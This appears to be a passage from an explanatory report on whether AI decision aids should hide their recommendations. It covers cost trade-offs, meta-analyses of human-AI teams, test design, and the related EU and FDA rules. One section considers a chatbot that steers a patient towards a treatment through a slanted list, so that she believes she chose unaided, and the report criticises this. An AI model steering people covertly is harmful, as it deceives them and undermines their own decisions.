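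### Time, unequal harms and skill

A less accurate design can still be the better choice, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, even when some do more harm than others. In an invented example, auditors check 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are fraudulent. If the tool hides its flags and shows only the evidence, the auditors are no longer reassured when an invoice has no flag. They catch more of the frauds that the tool missed, but also accuse more honest suppliers.

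| | Flags shown | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds missed | 30 | 20 |
| Honest suppliers accused | 40 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| Cost if a missed fraud costs £5,000 and a false accusation £500 | £170,000 | £135,000 |
| Cost if a missed fraud costs £5,000 and a false accusation £2,000 | £230,000 | £240,000 |

Hiding the flags prevents 10 missed frauds but causes 30 more false accusations. It is therefore worthwhile if a missed fraud is more than three times as harmful as a false accusation, even though it lowers accuracy. A change in how much evidence the auditors require before accusing someone can produce this kind of trade-off, which is a good reason to report missed frauds and false accusations separately.

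The cost of the extra time is easier to estimate. In the income experiment, people took about 10 seconds longer per case when they had to open the evidence themselves than when they saw only a recommendation. Over 1,000 invoices that is about three hours, or £120 at £40 an hour, which is very little compared with the costs in the table. For small expense claims, where a mistake might cost £5, the extra time would have to prevent about 24 mistakes per thousand claims to cover its cost. Extra time also matters more when patients are waiting, because a radiologist who spends longer on each scan may diagnose the last patient of the day too late.

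The effect on skill is the hardest to value, because it builds up slowly. In Gajos and Mamykina's experiments, people learned from explanations shown without a recommendation, but a single short session can't show how much skill an auditor would gain or lose over a year. If a design raises people's unassisted accuracy by five percentage points and the tool is unavailable for a tenth of cases, the direct benefit is roughly half a point of overall accuracy. The indirect benefit could be larger, since a more skilled auditor should also be better at catching the tool's mistakes.

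### When people and AI do better together

The break-even point shows which design makes people more accurate, but the AI alone might be more accurate than people using either design. At the house-price rates, and again assuming two possible answers, people using the hypothesis-driven design are more accurate than the AI only when it is right less than about 66% of the time. For people shown the recommendation, the threshold is about 59%. So when the AI is right between about 66% and 76% of the time, hiding its recommendation would make people more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone.

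People working with AI often seem to do worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

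People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

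The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They seemed to gain when people created something, such as text or an image (g = 0.19), but the gain was not statistically significant by itself. Recommendations are mostly withheld in tasks with fixed options.

In October 2026 the same researchers published a larger synthesis of experiments with generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found nearly the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI's performance alone, so only those could contribute to the second figure.

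AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this synthesis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. An agent from a different company's model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong figures in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Errors are still possible, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because that analysis used human reviewers and almost entirely different studies.

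Both analyses are slightly biased against combinations. They compare each combination with the better of two measured scores, and the higher score tends to be inflated by chance, so the standard is a little too high. This bias is unlikely to explain losses as large as those found where the AI was clearly better.

Neither analysis shows whether withholding the recommendation helps. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in that analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their solo performance when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers treat such comparisons as exploratory. The experiments differed in many ways besides the explanations.

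The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. Jain and colleagues took a similar approach by sending people only the doubtful sentences, where people do better than the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* describes another arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person settles any disagreement. Because people don't see the AI's recommendation, they can't be anchored on it. Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The first person and the AI will both be right on 52.5% of cases and disagree on 40%, and the organisation must pay for a second opinion on each disagreement. The second person gets 70% of the disagreements right, which adds 28 points and brings accuracy to 80.5%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and AI often find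 the same cases hard.

### How to test a design

A test needs at least three randomly assigned groups: one with no AI, one with only the recommendation, and one with the design being tested. The participants should resemble the eventual users.

The group without AI provides the baseline. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, counted an answer as over-reliance whenever both the AI and the person were wrong. By that measure, tutors who saw only the AI's label over-relied 66% of the time, and members of the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI output had a significantly lower rate, and only the difference between the rates can be attributed to the AI.

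The group that sees only the recommendation should get no explanation, because an explanation can be persuasive on its own. If the new design hides the recommendation but keeps the explanation, a fourth group should see both, so that it differs from the new design's group only in seeing the recommendation.

In the experiment, the AI should be wrong as often as it will be in use, which requires a large sample. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of the cases participants see, and the researcher wants to detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%. By the usual statistical standards, each group must give about 390 answers to cases the AI gets wrong, so each group must judge about 3,900 cases. That takes 195 people per group judging 20 cases each, and more if one person's answers tend to resemble one another.

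An easier method is to include extra mistakes, then use the formula to calculate accuracy at the real error rate. People may notice the mistakes and become more suspicious than they would be at work, but a smaller trial at the real rate can check for this.

The results should show accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time without help and 82.6% of the time with a language model. When a citation supported the model's advice, physicians who had been wrong were more likely to accept correct advice (77%, against 34% without a citation), but physicians who had been right were much less likely to resist incorrect advice (35%, against 92%). The overall improvement doesn't show this effect, and someone who saw only that figure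 might conclude that citations make people more critical.

With these separate figures, an organisation can recalculate the break-even point whenever it updates its AI. It should also record time per case, misses and false alarms, and decide how much weight to give each before seeing the results. Otherwise, people will be tempted to choose weights that favour the design they already like.

The guessing test should come before the main one, because if participants can guess the recommendation from the new display, a small difference between the groups is weak evidence about the effect of hiding it.

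The whole comparison then needs repeating with experienced users, because quotations stopped helping fact-checkers once they had practice. Giving every group a few cases without any AI at the start, and again some months later, would show whether the design builds or erodes people's skill.

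## Candour, hidden steering and legal duties when a recommendation is withheld

A person who asks a question usually expects to get the answer if there is one. If she later learns that the software had an answer and didn't display it, she may feel deceived, even if the design helped her decide well.

Suppose a woman with torn knee cartilage asks a chatbot whether to have surgery or physiotherapy. The chatbot would recommend physiotherapy, but its developer has designed it to list the benefits and risks of both treatments and leave the choice to her.

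### The case against hiding the answer

A list of options can still favour one of them after the AI system's recommendation is removed. It might describe four complications of surgery and only one drawback of physiotherapy. Even if every statement is true, the list could lead a patient to choose physiotherapy and believe she had worked it out for herself.

A recommendation would at least give her something to dispute. She could ask whether it accounts for her job, which involves kneeling all day, or ask her surgeon what is wrong with it. She could object to a slanted list only if she first noticed what was missing. Outsiders would also find the slant harder to detect. A researcher can easily count how often a chatbot recommends surgery, but measuring the slant of a thousand lists takes far more work.

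Withholding a recommendation can also be unhelpful. If a patient takes a drug that makes surgery dangerous, the chatbot should tell her at once that surgery is a bad idea. Leaving her to infer this from a list, in order to protect her independence, would put her health at risk.

### The case for hiding it

The chatbot has no information about how much a patient with a knee problem minds an operation, or how soon she must be back at work. Two patients with identical knees could sensibly choose different treatments. A recommendation therefore includes a guess about her priorities, which she may mistake for a medical finding.

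A patient may also struggle to resist a bad recommendation. In Khanna and colleagues' study, wrong recommendations drew even medical students away from the right drug, and patients have less training than they do.

These arguments mostly concern different parts of her question. How much each treatment is likely to reduce her pain is a factual matter, and if the evidence favours one of them, it is hard to justify keeping that from someone who has asked. Whether the difference is worth an operation is for her to decide. A conditional recommendation can tell her what the evidence favours and still leave that decision to her. For example, the chatbot could tell her that it recommends physiotherapy unless she can't spare three months for it. She can dispute that and see which of her circumstances would change it. The recommendation could still anchor her, but it is much more candid than a list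 that covertly steers her towards the same choice.

The patient never agreed to have her judgement exercised in this way. The auditor from earlier sections, by contrast, knows that the fraud tool hides its flags until she has answered, and her job is to provide a second opinion. Her employer can explain the arrangement and the reason for it during training.

If a developer still wants to withhold the recommendation from patients, the chatbot should disclose that it has one and show it on request. The software should also gather the evidence before it generates a recommendation. Otherwise the recommendation can affect which evidence appears, as it did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. This order won't remove every slant, because the same model still chooses the evidence, and in the house-price study even correct facts could all point to the wrong answer. Doctors could check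 some of the evidence lists for missing facts. If most readers choose physiotherapy, that alone doesn't show the lists are slanted, since the evidence may really favour it.

### When people know that a prediction exists

Telling the patient about a hidden recommendation might affect her choice too. The closest evidence is *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024), a working paper about predictions of people's own behaviour. The researchers gave 754 people in the US and the UK 200 points each, worth £2, and asked how many they would send to an anonymous stranger. Economists call this a dictator game because the stranger has no say.

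Participants first answered questions about themselves, such as their age and income. They then learned that an AI tool could use such information to predict how much they would send. It predicted one of three ranges, such as 51 to 100 points, and had been right 61.7% of the time in tests on earlier data. Only some participants saw their prediction. For one group, a "human expert" had decided whether they would see it.

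| What participants learned before deciding | Average share sent |
|---|---|
| They would not receive a prediction (no reason given) | 35.8% |
| The AI's prediction | 31.5% |
| The AI's prediction, which an expert had approved showing | 31.7% |
| They would not receive a prediction, because an expert had found the tool unhelpful | 29.1% |

People sent the least money when they knew that someone had deliberately withheld the prediction, 6.7 percentage points less than people who were simply told they wouldn't get one (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 12.5 points). Gorny and colleagues suggest that participants were punishing unkindness. If so, the punishment fell on the stranger who would have received the money, who had nothing to do with the decision to withhold the prediction.

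The result is fragile. The group whose expert withheld the prediction had only about 65 people, judging from the published averages. They did not send significantly more or less than people whose expert had approved the tool. The difference between the two groups without a prediction in how far people strayed outside the AI's predicted range was significant in one test (p = 0.025), but not in the rank-based test that the researchers used for their main analysis (p = 0.112).

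It would also be a mistake to conclude that disclosure is harmful. The people who sent most knew about the tool as well, and knew that they would not see its prediction. No group was unaware of the tool, so the experiment can't show what disclosure does. The two groups without a prediction differed in the reason they received. One got none, and the other learned that an expert had rejected the tool, which is a criticism of the tool as well as a refusal to share its output. (The "experts" were three people from a small preliminary survey who used AI at least once a week. One of them rejected the tool.)

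A prediction of someone's generosity also differs greatly from medical advice. There was no correct amount to send, so sending less was not an error. People may dislike having their behaviour predicted, and the participants who most resent threats to their freedom did react more strongly to predictions. The patient wants help with her knee, so she has less reason to resist the advice.

The experiment therefore gives only weak support for wording a disclosure carefully, and it doesn't justify withholding the disclosure. "An expert has decided not to show you the recommendation" sounds like a judgment of the user or the tool. It would probably be better to tell the user that the chatbot has a recommendation, that it is showing the evidence first so that she can weigh it, and that she can see the recommendation whenever she likes. A researcher could test this by comparing that message with a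 message that offers no way to see the recommendation, and with no disclosure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their chatbots should behave. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should share relevant information by default. Creating a false impression through selective framing counts as deception, so a deliberately slanted list would break the rules even if every item were true. Claude should also avoid being deliberately vague, but it may openly decline to answer. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should give balanced information and may keep its opinion to itself while acknowledging that it has one. Where the evidence is clear, it should generally state the conclusion plainly.

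The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users in pursuit of the model's own agenda. They treat concealing relevant facts and emphasising facts selectively as possible forms of steering, and present the model's role as helping people make their own decisions. The first version, from May 2024, called for helpful information on medical, legal and financial questions without regulated advice.

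These aims conflict when the patient asks which treatment to choose. Sharing relevant information and speaking plainly favour a direct answer, while leaving the decision to her favours setting out the options. OpenAI's early position on regulated advice also favours setting out the options, but omitting a well-supported conclusion could amount to concealing something relevant. Anthropic's approach lets Claude acknowledge that it has an opinion on a contested question without giving it, which is close to withholding a recommendation while disclosing that it exists. This approach suits questions about her priorities better than questions about the medical evidence.

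Both companies revise these documents, so a developer who depends on a particular rule should check the version in force. The documents also describe what the companies intend, and a chatbot may behave differently.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which incorporates the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output.

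Article 14 mentions systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions, so showing only evidence and hiding the answer doesn't exempt a tool from the duty. But the article doesn't require the recommendation to be visible or hidden, or people to answer first. Article 13, in RGPD's reprint, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, and to come with clear instructions.

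If Yocco is right that warnings don't get rid of anchoring, a provider could make every user aware of automation bias without changing their decisions much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if the provider builds a good display, the employer decides how much time people have to use it.

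Hiding a recommendation from the decision-maker may also complicate an organisation's duties to the person affected. *Article 86*, also on the European Commission's site, lets people ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions that harm them, and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose a bank's software scores a loan applicant and chooses which facts the loan officer sees, but the bank hides the score from the officer. If the officer refuses the loan based on those facts, the bank could hardly claim that the AI played no part. A sensible bank would keep a record of what the software selected and what it hid.

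The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU's product-safety laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). They would apply to the patient's chatbot only if the Act classified it as high-risk.

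### The United States' rules for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its latest guidance on decision aids, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaces a version issued earlier that month. This non-binding guidance explains which software the FDA considers exempt from device regulation.

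To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information and support a clinician's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. It must also let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could qualify for an exemption from the device rules only if it gave clinicians a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' argument that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment. The FDA still interprets the law as excluding software that gives a single specific answer from the exemption. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate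 and the other conditions are met. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". A developer whose software finds one drug slightly better than another may be safer offering both. The guidance accepts a ranked list, but such a list can steer people as strongly as a single answer, and may have done so with the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study.

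For the clinician to be able to review a recommendation, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the medical information the software needs, and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results;
- the relevant facts about the particular patient, and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

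The FDA also wants the most important information to come first, so that clinicians aren't overloaded. Developers may use another approach if it lets clinicians review the basis for the recommendation.

It is doubtful that reviewing the basis for a recommendation will protect clinicians from over-reliance, because explanations have often increased it. But those explanations mostly supported the recommendation. A notice that a test result is missing, or that the developers never tested the algorithm on patients like this one, might work better because it gives the doctor a reason to doubt the recommendation.

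The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider anything else. The software whose recommendations seemed to help clinicians in the simulated emergencies would therefore be regulated as a device, though not prohibited. Tools that analyse X-rays or photographs of moles are also devices, whether they display a diagnosis or only the evidence for each possible diagnosis.

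The exemption covers only software for clinicians. Software that supports or provides recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk products. Under the guidance, even an unranked list of treatment options counts as a recommendation, so an app made to help patients choose between surgery and physiotherapy would probably be a device whether or not it favoured one. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because the definition depends on the software's intended use.
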